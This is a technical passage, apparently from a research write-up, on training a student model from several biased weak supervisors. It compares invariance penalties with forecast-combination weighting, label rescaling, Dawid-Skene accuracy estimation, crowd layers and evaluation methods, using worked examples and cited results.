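Forecasters estimate $\Sigma$ by comparing past forecasts with what happened. The invariant student needs no such record, because $a^2$ is the same for every combination and so cannot affect the choice. The two conditions take the place of the record, and where they fail the weights can be badly wrong. This is how the weights compare when the forecaster knows the outcomes and minimizes the mean squared error:

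| Example | Weights from invariance | Weights from known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal shared bias | 3.5 and -2.5 | 3.5 and -2.5 |
| Separate biases | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Unequal accuracy | -0.5 and 1.5 | 2 and -1 |
| Unequal knowledge | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

When one supervisor knows more than the other, invariance learning relies entirely on the less-informed one, whereas a forecaster would rely entirely on the better-informed one. This happens because a calibrated supervisor's errors are correlated with the truth. One who knows little keeps their estimates close to zero, which is too low when the truth is +1 and too high when it is -1.

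The match with forecasting also assumes that the student can represent every error. Li and Cai show that the minimum-variance weights can be a poor choice when it cannot, because they give little weight to a supervisor with large errors even if the student would filter out most of them. IRMv1 avoids this problem because its penalty depends on the labels only through their correlation with the student's predictions, so errors the student cannot represent do not affect it.

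Suppose the supervisors are $0.2T + 0.4b$ and $0.2T + 0.3b + 0.5c$, where $c$ is a feature that the student cannot compute. The minimum-variance weights are about 0.85 and 0.15, and a student trained on the combined labels predicts about $0.2T + 0.38b$, which always has the same sign as the bias $b$. Because the student cannot compute $c$, the second supervisor is equivalent to $0.2T + 0.3b$ under IRMv1. The weights become -3 and 4, which cancel the bias, so the student is always right. With a more capable student that could compute $c$, IRMv1 would give the minimum-variance weights, and the student would be right half the time.

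Pooled training corresponds to the simple average of the forecasts. There is reason to be cautious about more elaborate weights, because a simple average often does better in practice than weights that should be superior in theory. Wang and colleagues describe this "forecast combination puzzle" in their review. In M4, a large forecasting competition, a simple average of forecasts came third on yearly series. The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from limited data. Studies in the review found that weights based only on each forecaster's accuracy did better than weights that also used the correlations between errors. But accuracy-based weights are always positive, so they could not cancel a bias that all supervisors share.

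### One fewer bias than supervisors

Three supervisors have two independent differences, supervisor 2 minus supervisor 1 and supervisor 3 minus supervisor 1. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between supervisors 2 and 3. In general, $m$ supervisors have at most $m - 1$ independent differences, and each rules out one direction for the student's predictions.

The same limit follows from counting equations. Suppose the supervisors are equally correlated with the truth and share $K$ bias features, with labelling functions

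$$y_e = aT + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ek}\, b_k$$

To cancel every bias, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_e w_e = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_e w_e c_{ek} = 0 \ \text{for each } k$$

These are $K + 1$ equations in $m$ unknowns. If the biases vary freely between supervisors, a solution exists only when $m$ is at least $K + 1$, so $m$ supervisors can cancel at most $m - 1$ bias features.

Having too few supervisors can be worse than not using invariance at all. Consider these three, who are each right 60% of the time:

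$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= 0.2T + 0.3b_1 + 0.3b_2 \\ y_2 &= 0.2T + 0.5b_1 + 0.3b_2 \\ y_3 &= 0.2T + 0.3b_1 + 0.5b_2 \end{aligned}$$

| Supervisors used | Pooled training | Invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 100% |

With the first two supervisors, invariant training removes $b_1$ and leaves $0.2T + 0.3b_2$, which has the sign of $b_2$. Pooled training keeps both biases, but they have opposite signs on half of the inputs and mostly cancel, so the truth determines the sign there. Adding the third supervisor makes it possible to remove both biases, with weights of 4, -1.5 and -1.5.

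The limit is an upper bound. Supervisors with the same bias at equal strength have no differences to use, however many there are. If each supervisor has its own bias, there is always one difference too few, because every new supervisor adds one difference and one bias. The student can then only average the biases, as in the example with separate biases. Extra supervisors also don't help if their accuracy varies. Once the differences span the truth as well as all the biases, the zero predictor is the only solution left, as in the previous section when a third supervisor was slightly more accurate than the other two.

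Two supervisors are enough to cancel even a complicated preference if all supervisors share it at different strengths. More may be needed if their preferences take many different forms. Suppose answers have ten two-valued properties, and a supervisor may respond to any of them or to any pair in combination, for example by favouring long answers only when the tone is confident. With 10 single properties and 45 pairs, it could take 56 supervisors to cancel every mixture. Ahuja and colleagues prove a guarantee for IRM in which the number of environments grows similarly. It is of the order of $n^p$ for models that are polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ input features.

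### What the theorems on IRM require

Two earlier results also count environments, both for linear models. Theorem 9 in the IRM paper concerns labels of the form

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e$$

where $Z_1$ contains the stable features and $\varepsilon^e$ is noise that is independent of them. The learner sees a $d$-dimensional linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other features, which may be correlated with the noise. The theorem gives conditions under which a predictor that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments. If the representation has rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent directions of the input, the number of environments must exceed

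$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

For $d = 100$, the formula gives 199 environments at rank 1, 100 at rank 10 and 52 at rank 50, so a representation that discards less information needs fewer environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. For their simulations with 20 input features, half of them stable, the formula gives 12 environments, but IRM recovered the stable weights more accurately than pooled training with only three.

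The environments must also be sufficiently different. For every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$$

must span more than $d - r$ dimensions as $e$ runs over the environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every choice of the matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$, which describe how the inputs vary together. When supervisors share their inputs, these matrices are all the same, so the "almost every" gives no assurance.

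In this section's setting, the condition fails for a student that keeps only the truth. Its representation has rank 1, so the vectors would have to span all $d$ dimensions. If the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated with the truth, we can choose an $x$ that contains only bias features. Every vector then contains only bias features too, so the vectors can't span the direction of the truth, however many supervisors there are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since invariant training recovers the truth in several of the examples above.

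Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold. In their model, stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while $d_e$ environmental features have a relation that varies. Every feature is Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the label. If the number of environments $E > d_e$, then, apart from degenerate cases, every invariant predictor that uses any features uses only stable ones. If $E \le d_e$, some predictor that uses environmental features passes the invariance test and has lower risk than the best predictor without them, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

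Their proof also counts equations. Let $\mu_e$ be the centre of the environmental features for label +1 in environment $e$, and $\sigma_e^2$ their variance. A direction $p$ of unit length passes the test if

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde{\mu} \quad \text{for every } e$$

with the same number $\tilde{\mu}$ each time, because the best coefficient on $p^\top z_e$, the position along that direction, is then $2\tilde{\mu}$ in every environment. There is one equation per environment and there are $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution generally exists as long as $E$ is at most $d_e$. It need not be a minor flaw, either. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built only from environmental features can pass the test and still make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor.

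A simulation tested the threshold with three stable and six environmental features. The stable features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones gave 99.8% as long as their relation to the label did not change. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as pooled training when the test data reversed that relation. With seven or more, it came close to the best stable predictor. In some runs it succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because the misleading solution was then a single point that the optimizer could easily miss. The formula from Theorem 9 would require more than nine environments. Without careful tuning, training often collapsed to the pooled solution.

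Neither theorem applies directly to supervisors who share inputs, because in both models the distribution of the inputs changes between environments. But the required count carries over, since Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis requires at least $d_e + 1$ environments for $d_e$ environmental features and the algebra above requires at least $K + 1$ supervisors for $K$ biases. With only $E$ environments, too few to meet this requirement, their construction keeps $d_e + 1 - E$ environmental directions. Similarly, $m$ supervisors leave $K + 1 - m$ directions of bias that the penalty cannot detect.

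Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that no number of training environments protects a nonlinear student in new environments. They construct a predictor that matches the best stable one on almost all training inputs and the pooled one on the rest. With 100 environmental features, these exceptions can be fewer than four in a million training inputs, too few to produce a noticeable penalty. But if the environmental features at test time are far enough from those in training, nearly every test input is an exception. This would not affect a student that works on the same kind of inputs its supervisors labelled, but it would matter if the student later took on tasks unlike any the supervisors saw.

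### Why near-copies give unstable weights

Two versions of the same small model count as two supervisors, but their difference may be too small to be useful. Suppose supervisor 1 is $0.3T + 0.5b$, and consider several possible partners:

| Supervisor 2 | Weights | Student's prediction | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3T + 0.7b$ | 3.5 and -2.5 | $0.30T$ | 100% |
| $0.315T + 0.7b$ | 3.6 and -2.6 | $0.26T - 0.02b$ | 100% |
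| $0.3T + 0.52b$ | 26 and -25 | $0.30T$ | 100% |
| $0.31T + 0.52b$ | 27 and -26 | $0.04T - 0.02b$ | 100% |
| $0.315T + 0.52b$ | 24.2 and -23.2 | $-0.05T + 0.04b$ | 0% |

In the last three rows, the second supervisor is nearly a copy of the first, and the student has to magnify their small difference about 25 times to cancel the bias. This also magnifies any difference in accuracy, so raising the second supervisor's accuracy from 65% to 65.75% makes a student that was always right always wrong. The same change has little effect when the second supervisor's bias is 0.7.

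The gap that ruined the student was 0.015, and chance can produce a gap of this size. If the near-copies label 8,192 shared inputs and their random mistakes are independent, the measured gap between their correlations with the truth has a standard error of about 0.013. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 52,000 shared inputs.

Forecasters have the same difficulty. Radchenko and colleagues point out that the formula for two weights breaks down when the errors are perfectly correlated and equally large, and that near this point a small change in the estimates can move a weight from strongly positive to strongly negative. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), the variance of the estimated weight is proportional to $1/(1 - \rho^2)$. This factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 50 at 0.99.

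Forecasters usually deal with negative weights by setting them to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) describes forbidding negative weights as a form of shrinkage, because the resulting weights are the same as those that smaller estimated variances and covariances would have given. When supervisors share a bias to unequal degrees, this constraint would prevent the student from removing it. The student would put all the weight on the less biased supervisor and still judge answers by length.

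As a compromise, Radchenko and colleagues suggest allowing negative weights down to a limit chosen from the data. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. In the example with an unequal shared bias, a limit of -1.5 would be enough for the student to predict $0.3T + 0.2b$, which has the right sign for every answer.

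A moderate invariance penalty sets such a limit without anyone choosing it for each pair of supervisors. With a V-REx penalty weight of 100, the student in that example gets weights of exactly 2.5 and -1.5. For the near-copies $0.3T + 0.5b$ and $0.3T + 0.52b$, the same penalty gives weights of 1 and 0, so the student copies the first supervisor. It keeps the bias, as it would under pooled training, but does not magnify the small difference between the supervisors, which may be noise.

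## Making supervisors comparable before imposing invariance

When supervisors differ in accuracy, an invariance penalty can remove the truth and keep a bias. The main fix is to rescale the labels before training with the penalty, so that every supervisor has the same correlation with the truth. This works well if the developer knows how accurate each supervisor is, but modest mistakes about accuracy can undo the benefit.

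### Dividing labels by their correlation with the truth

Take the supervisors $0.6T + 0.2b$ and $0.2T + 0.2b$, who are right 80% and 60% of the time. Without rescaling, the invariant student predicts $0.2b$. Dividing each supervisor's labels by $a_e$ gives

$$\frac{y_1}{0.6} = T + 0.33b, \qquad \frac{y_2}{0.2} = T + b$$

The rescaled supervisors differ only in their bias. IRMv1 gives them weights of 1.5 and -0.5, which cancel the bias, so the student predicts $T$.

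If a supervisor makes different shares of mistakes on correct and incorrect answers, the labels also need a shift. With $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ again the supervisor's error rates on correct and incorrect answers, the corrected label is

$$\tilde{Y}_e = \frac{Y_e - (\beta_e - \alpha_e)}{1 - \alpha_e - \beta_e}$$

For a lenient supervisor with $\alpha_e = 0.1$ and $\beta_e = 0.3$, a label of +1 becomes 1.33 and a label of -1 becomes -2. The corrected labels then average $0.9 \times 1.33 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1$ for correct answers and -1 for incorrect ones. These averages are the same for every supervisor, so the truth passes the invariance test without requiring equal error rates.

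In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) use the same correction to check whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. They assume that a labeller's error rates do not depend on the model's score once the true label is fixed. A supervisor who favours long answers can violate this assumption. The correction makes the supervisor's labels right on average across all correct answers and across all incorrect ones, but they are still too high for long answers and too low for short ones. The invariance penalty has to remove the remaining error.

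It can do so only if the ratio of bias to accuracy, $c_e/a_e$, differs between supervisors. The supervisors $0.6T + 0.3b$ and $0.2T + 0.1b$ both become $T + 0.5b$, so there is no difference between them for the penalty to act on.

With exact values of $a_e$, the repaired student is as good as any weighted combination of the supervisors can be, by squared error. To see why, take any combination $f$ of the labelling functions, scaled so that $\mathbb{E}[fT] = 1$. If we multiply $f$ by the number that best fits the truth, the remaining error is

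$$\min_c \mathbb{E}\left[(T - cf)^2\right] = 1 - \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}$$

This error shrinks as the mean square of $f$ shrinks. After rescaling, every combination with weights that sum to one has $\mathbb{E}[fT] = 1$, and IRMv1 selects the one with the smallest mean square. It therefore returns a multiple of the least-squares prediction of the truth from the supervisors. Rescaling also repairs the example with unequal knowledge, where the supervisors are $0.2u + 0.6v$ and $0.2u$. Their correlations with the truth are 0.4 and 0.04, and the student now predicts $0.5u + 1.5v$. It relies on the better-informed supervisor and is right 80% of the time, up from 60%.

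Rescaling makes labels noisier. Dividing by 0.2 turns labels of +1 and -1 into +5 and -5, most of which is random error. By Hanada and Futami's variance formula, the corrected labels of a supervisor who is right 60% of the time have 13.5 times the variance of those of one who is right 80% of the time, so an equally precise average requires 13.5 times as many of them. At 52% accuracy, the factor is about 350.

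Rescaling also brings back V-REx's problem with numerical labels whose noise differs between supervisors. When errors are symmetric, the square of a corrected label is $1/a_e^2$, which is 2.8 for one supervisor in the first example and 25 for the other. A very large V-REx penalty would push the student to put a weight of almost 17 on length to make the risks equal. Subtracting $1/a_e^2$ from each supervisor's risk prevents this. IRMv1 and ICorr do not have the problem.

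### How sensitive the repair is

Suppose the developer thinks the two supervisors in the first example are right 75% and 65% of the time, when the true figures are 80% and 60%. The developer divides by 0.5 and 0.3, which gives $1.2T + 0.4b$ and $0.67T + 0.67b$. The weights become -0.5 and 1.5, and the student predicts $0.4T + 0.8b$. An error of five percentage points in each accuracy therefore makes the student judge answers by length.

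| Assumed accuracies | Ratio of assumed correlations | Student's prediction | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 65% | 1.67 | $0.40T + 0.80b$ | 50% |
| 78%, 62% | 2.33 | $1.00T + 0.50b$ | 100% |
| 80%, 60% (true) | 3 | $1.00T$ | 100% |
| 82%, 58% | 4 | $0.75T - 0.25b$ | 100% |

Apart from its overall size, the prediction depends only on the ratio of the two assumed correlations. It gives more weight to the truth than to length if the ratio is above 2. The true ratio is 3, so in this example overstating the gap between the supervisors is safer than understating it.

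A developer can estimate each correlation by multiplying gold labels by the supervisor's labels and averaging. Under a normal approximation, the chance of producing a student that follows length is nearly 20% with estimates from 100 gold labels and about 3% with 400.

The danger comes from combining rescaling with invariance. When a developer only averages the corrected labels, Hanada and Futami bound the error from each labeller by the mistake in its estimated error rates divided by the estimated gap $1 - \alpha_e - \beta_e$. With the misjudged accuracies above and equal weights, the average is off by at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A student trained on that average would predict $0.93T + 0.53b$, which still has the right sign for every answer. The invariance penalty instead removes whatever differs between the rescaled supervisors, and the misjudged accuracies make them differ more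 in how much they depend on the truth than in how much they depend on length.

Pooled training on the original labels would also have been right in this example, with no risk. Rescaling is more valuable when the biases are stronger. For example, the supervisors $0.4T + 0.5b$ and $0.2T + 0.4b$ are right 70% and 60% of the time. A student trained on their pooled labels follows length, as does one given invariance training without rescaling. With rescaling, the student predicts $T$. The true ratio of correlations is 2, but the student remains right about every answer as long as the assumed ratio is above 1.5.

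### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without gold labels, a developer can try to infer each supervisor's accuracy from how often the supervisors agree. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model (1979), which assumes that once the true label is known, one supervisor's label carries no information about another's.

For balanced classes and symmetric errors, three supervisors are enough and the calculation is short. Independence gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] = a_1 a_2$, and the same holds for the other pairs, so

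$$a_1^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2]\, \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_3]}{\mathbb{E}[Y_2 Y_3]}$$

Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 62% of the inputs, 1 and 3 on 56%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The average products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The formula gives $a_1 = 0.6$, and its counterparts give $a_2 = 0.4$ and $a_3 = 0.2$, for accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. Supervisors with accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% would agree equally often, so choosing the signs requires an assumption, usually that the supervisors are better than chance.

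The general model allows unequal classes and separate error rates for each class. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe the usual way to fit it, an algorithm called expectation maximization (EM). For labels of +1 and -1, it works as follows:

1. Start with rough guesses of the true labels, for example from a majority vote, and compute the share $\pi$ of correct answers and each supervisor's error rates from them.
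2. For each input $i$, compute the probability $q_i$ that the true label is +1, given all the supervisors' labels:

$$q_i = \frac{\pi \prod_e P(Y_{ie} \mid T = +1)}{\pi \prod_e P(Y_{ie} \mid T = +1) + (1 - \pi) \prod_e P(Y_{ie} \mid T = -1)}$$

3. Recompute the error rates, counting each input as correct with weight $q_i$ and as incorrect with weight $1 - q_i$. For example, $\alpha_e$ is the total $q_i$ of the inputs that supervisor $e$ marked incorrect, divided by the total $q_i$ of all inputs. Set $\pi$ to the average $q_i$.
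4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the best of the three supervisors above marks an answer as correct and the other two mark it as incorrect. Under the model, the odds that it is correct are $\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 1.14$, so the answer is slightly more likely to be correct than incorrect, despite the majority vote. EM can converge to a local optimum, so its result can depend on the starting guesses.

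The method often improves on majority voting when people supply the labels. Ibrahim and colleagues report that, on three datasets from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, it reduced the share of wrong labels from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%.

At least three supervisors are generally needed. Hanada and Futami prove that two are generally not enough, using a family of cases in which $a_1 a_2 = 0.24$. The accuracies could be 80% and 70%, or 90% and 65%, or 65% and 90%. In every case, both supervisors mark half of the answers as correct and they agree on 62%, so no amount of such data can distinguish the cases. The ratio of correlations used for rescaling could be anywhere from 0.24 to just over 4.

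With a single supervisor, even the inputs do not help determine how accurate the supervisor is. In their example, a score $z$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the supervisor gives a positive label with probability $0.35 + 0.3z$. A supervisor who is right 80% of the time would do this if the true share of positives were $0.25 + 0.5z$, and so would one who is right 90% of the time if the true share were $0.3125 + 0.375z$.

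Two supervisors are enough if the inputs fall into two groups with different shares of correct answers and each supervisor has the same error rates in both groups. Hanada and Futami form the groups from a model's scores. But if one group contained more long answers, a supervisor biased toward long answers would have different error rates in the two groups, which would violate the assumption.

The correction can be very effective where its assumptions hold. Hanada and Futami simulated independent labellers on income data and estimated the error rates from the noisy labels alone. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the true frequencies started at 6.6 points. Adjusting the probabilities to fit the raw labels increased it to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to fit the corrected labels reduced it to 0.8.

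### What a shared bias does to the estimates

A shared bias breaks the assumption of independent errors. If every supervisor favours long answers, they will tend to mark the same incorrect long answers as correct. The average product of two supervisors' labels becomes $a_1 a_2 + c_1 c_2$, and the Dawid-Skene calculation counts both terms as accuracy. Three supervisors with the labelling function $0.3T + 0.5b$ are right 65% of the time, but the formula estimates 79%.

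When the biases differ in strength, the ratios of the estimates are wrong too, which is worse for rescaling. If we add a third supervisor, $0.2T + 0.6b$, to the pair from the first example, the true accuracies are 80%, 60% and 60%, but the formula gives about 74%, 66% and 74%. The estimated ratio of correlations for the first two supervisors is 1.5, below the threshold of 2. If the developer rescales those two supervisors' labels with these estimates, the student puts three times as much weight on length as on the truth.

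A better estimator would not help in this case. Exchanging the roles of $T$ and $b$ swaps the first and third supervisors and leaves the second unchanged, so we would see the same kind of data whether the first or the third supervisor was the accurate one. *CARE* (2026) combines the verdicts of language models that judge other models' answers. It replaces the faulty assumption of independent errors with a model of hidden factors that sway all the judges, such as verbosity or formality. But in the symmetric example, we would still need outside information to tell which of two hidden factors is the truth.

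Collecting more judgements can make matters worse when reviewers share a bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that repeatedly asks reviewers whether a label is right. In its model, the log-odds that a reviewer approves a correct label are $w$ when no bias is active. For an incorrect label that a shared bias favours, they are $-w + d$, where $d$ is the strength of the bias. If $d$ is greater than $w$, reviewers approve the incorrect label more than half the time. A platform that treats their judgements as independent then becomes certain in the long run that the incorrect label is correct.

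A platform that allows for the bias avoids false certainty but may never learn whether a label is correct. When $d = 2w$, reviewers approve a correct label without the bias as often as an incorrect label with it, so more reviews don't change the odds between these two explanations. Suppose the platform initially gives a 70% chance that the label is correct and, independently, a 40% chance that the bias is active. If the label is incorrect and the bias is active, the platform's estimate that the label is correct settles at 78%, however many reviews it collects.

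A source with a different ratio of bias to accuracy breaks the deadlock. Invariance training after rescaling likewise requires $c_e/a_e$ to differ between supervisors. In simulations where errors were heavily penalized, JABER accepted wrong labels in 4% to 10% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for a version that assumed independence. The simulations gave JABER the true strengths of the biases, which a developer would have to measure.

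Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

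When only some supervisors share a bias, their labels alone may be enough to identify those supervisors. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that group supervisors whose labels are highly correlated, estimate one collective answer per group, and then combine the groups' answers. In a simulation with 80 labellers in four groups, this worked better than treating all the labellers as independent. It would not help with a bias that all the groups share.

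### What a few gold labels add

Li and Cai work out exactly what information is missing when there are no gold labels. Write $\bar{y}$ for the average of the labelling functions, $\bar{e} = \bar{y} - T$ for the error that the supervisors have in common, and $d_e = y_e - \bar{y}$ for supervisor $e$'s deviation from the average. For weights that sum to one, the mean squared error of the combined labels is

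$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_e w_e d_e\Big)^2\Big] + 2\sum_e w_e\, \mathbb{E}[d_e \bar{e}] + \mathbb{E}[\bar{e}^2]$$

The deviations are visible in the labels, so we can compute the first term. The last term is the same for all weights. The middle term depends on whether a supervisor's deviation adds to the common error or offsets it, and this affects which weights are best. Substituting the definition of $\bar{e}$ gives

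$$\mathbb{E}[d_e \bar{e}] = \mathbb{E}[d_e \bar{y}] - (a_e - \bar{a})$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average of the $a_e$. The labels determine everything on the right except the differences in $a_e$. Choosing the weights for $m$ supervisors therefore requires at most $m - 1$ further numbers, and rescaling requires the same kind of information.

Without it, two worlds with different truths can produce the same inputs and weak labels, as in the example from Li and Cai that the previous section mentioned. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent features, each +1 or -1 with equal probability, and suppose the student can compute $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisors' labels are

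$$y_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad y_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The truth is a number, equal to $\frac{1}{2}u + v$ in the first world and $-\frac{1}{2}u - v$ in the second. A student trained with weight $t$ on supervisor 1 and $1 - t$ on supervisor 2 predicts $(4t - 2)u + z$. Its mean squared error is $2 + (4t - 2.5)^2$ in the first world and $2 + (4t - 1.5)^2$ in the second, so the best $t$ is 5/8 in the first and 3/8 in the second. Equal weights give an error 0.25 above the minimum in both worlds, and no method without gold labels can guarantee a smaller error.

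Training a student may not even reduce error. If the student learns only from supervisor 1, its squared error is 1 higher than that supervisor's in the first world and 3 lower in the second.

Invariance training without rescaling does badly here. The parts of the two supervisors' labels that the student can represent are $2u + z$ and $-2u + z$. They differ by $4u$, so IRMv1 removes $u$ and predicts $z$. But $z$ has no connection with the truth in either world, while $u$ is the only part of the truth that the student can represent. In the first world, the average products of $2u + z$ and $-2u + z$ with the truth are 1 and -1. Dividing by these values gives $2u + z$ and $2u - z$, and invariance training then returns $2u$. In the second world, the same steps return $-2u$. Both predictions are too large but have the right direction. A developer can find out which world applies by averaging the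 product of $u$ and the gold labels. This average has an expected value of 0.5 in the first world and -0.5 in the second, and its standard error with 16 gold labels is 0.25.

The number of gold labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the student. Li and Cai prove that, for a student trained with squared error on fixed features and gold labels of +1 and -1, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most $(m - 1)/n$, where $m$ is the number of supervisors and $n$ is the number of gold labels. For five supervisors and 400 gold labels, this is 0.01. If there are at least three supervisors and each one's errors are uncorrelated with the students trained on the others, the weak labels supply all but one of the unknown numbers needed to set the weights, and the bound falls to $1/n$. This condition is a version of the Dawid-Skene assumption, and a bias shared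 by the supervisors would violate it. A random sample of gold labels can also miss rare kinds of input. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how closely a large model trained in the usual way would follow them.

### One output layer per supervisor

Another way to tolerate different accuracies is to share the student's representation across supervisors but learn a separate final mapping from it to each supervisor's labels.

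*Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) introduced an early version, the *crowd layer*. It works much like the forward correction described earlier, with a trainable matrix for each annotator that turns the network's class probabilities into a prediction of that annotator's label. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and uses the network's class probabilities to estimate the true label.

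Nothing in the training objective guarantees that these probabilities represent the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues write the predicted label distribution for annotator $e$ as $A_e f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the shared output and $A_e$ is the annotator's table of error rates. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$A_e f(x) = (A_e Q)\left(Q^{-1} f(x)\right)$$

Replacing the tables $A_e$ with $A_e Q$ and the output $f(x)$ with $Q^{-1} f(x)$ fits the labels equally well, as long as the new entries are valid probabilities. Rodrigues and Pereira were aware of this problem and advised against giving the crowd layer more parameters than necessary. They also started training with each matrix equal to the identity, which assumes at first that every annotator is right.

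Later methods add conditions that make the solution unique, apart from the names of the classes. One sufficient condition is that each class has an annotator who almost never mislabels it and an input that certainly belongs to it. GeoCrowdNet removes the need for such expert annotators by also rewarding shared outputs that spread widely over the possible class probabilities. COINNet allows for occasional inputs on which annotators make unusual errors, and treats these as outliers. Ibrahim and colleagues give these accuracies on three image datasets labelled by people:

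| Method | CIFAR-10N | LabelMe | ImageNet-15N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd layer | 87.4% | 82.8% | 61.4% |
| GeoCrowdNet | 87.2% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| COINNet | 92.1% | 87.6% | 93.7% |

Treating unusual inputs as outliers would not remove a general preference for long answers, because the bias is not confined to a few inputs. A simplified crowd layer with squared error illustrates how a shared output handles such a bias. The student learns one function $f$ and predicts supervisor $e$'s labels as $t_e f$. The best $f$ is the leading principal component of the labelling functions, the single pattern that accounts for more of their total mean square than any other. The table compares this crowd layer with invariance training on labels that have not been rescaled.

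| Supervisors | Shared output, up to scale | Accuracy of shared output | Accuracy of invariant student |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8T$ and $0.4T$ | $T$ | 100% | Predicts 0 |
| $0.6T + 0.2b$ and $0.2T + 0.2b$ | $T + 0.41b$ | 100% | 50% |
| $0.3T + 0.5b$ and $0.3T + 0.7b$ | $0.49T + b$ | 50% | 100% |

The shared output handles differences in accuracy well, but it keeps the strongest pattern in the labels even if that pattern is a bias.

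A wider shared representation could keep both $T$ and $b$ and predict every supervisor's labels exactly. It would retain any feature that any supervisor uses, so the developer would need a rule for recovering the truth from it. Averaging the supervisors' output layers gives the same predictions as pooled training. An invariance penalty could compare the output layers, which are $(0.3, 0.5)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$ in the last example and differ only in their weight on $b$. This again requires the supervisors to have equal correlations with the truth. The most direct rule is to discard the supervisors' output layers and fit a new one to gold labels. With two features, this means estimating only two weights, and the gold labels determine which feature is the truth.

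## Judging a trained student, and what experiments with several supervisors have found

A fair test of a student trained with an invariance penalty compares it with simpler alternatives, scores it separately where the supervisors agree and where they disagree, and checks whether the penalty worked as intended. Overall accuracy on gold labels is not enough, because an accurate student may owe its success to one good supervisor. If the student is inaccurate, the score doesn't show which of several problems could be the cause, and each may need a different fix.

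### Four comparisons

| Alternative | What it means if the invariant student does no better |
|---|---|
| Pooled training on the same labels | The penalty did not help |
| The best student trained on one supervisor | The other supervisors added nothing useful |
| Training on an accuracy-weighted average of the labels | Knowing the supervisors' accuracies would have been enough |
| Training on the available gold labels alone | The weak labels were unnecessary |

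For the second comparison, the developer should train a student on each supervisor and compare against the best of these students, because the most accurate supervisor may not produce the best student. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained separate students on labels from five small language models, which judged whether answers to science questions were correct. One supervisor was right 69.9% of the time and another 73.1%, but their students were about equally accurate, at 84.1% and 83.8%.

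For the third comparison, a common choice is to weight each supervisor by the log-odds that its label is right. Supervisors who are right 80% and 60% of the time get weights of 1.39 and 0.41. Positive weights cannot cancel a shared bias, so a student that clearly beats this weighted average has probably benefited from the differences between the supervisors' biases.

All the methods being compared should have the same gold labels. If the developer used 400 gold labels to rescale the supervisors' labels or choose the penalty weight, the alternatives should get those 400 too. A student trained on gold labels for every input is useful as the ceiling for PGR, but it is not a realistic alternative.

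### Scores where supervisors agree and disagree

Gold labels divide the test inputs into those that both supervisors label correctly, those that only one labels correctly, and those that both get wrong. The table shows the student's accuracy in each group for four of the earlier two-supervisor examples, assuming that the supervisors' random mistakes are independent.

| Example | Student | Both right | Split | Both wrong |
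|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal shared bias | Pooled | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| | Invariant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal shared bias | Either | 84% | 27% | 3% |
| Separate biases | Either | 90% | 71% | 16% |
| Unequal accuracy | Pooled | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Invariant | 64% | 40% | 17% |

When the penalty removes a shared bias, the largest gain is on inputs that both supervisors get wrong. If both students score close to zero on those inputs, the supervisors probably share a bias at equal strength. In that case, a stronger penalty would not help, and the developer would need gold labels or a supervisor with a different bias.

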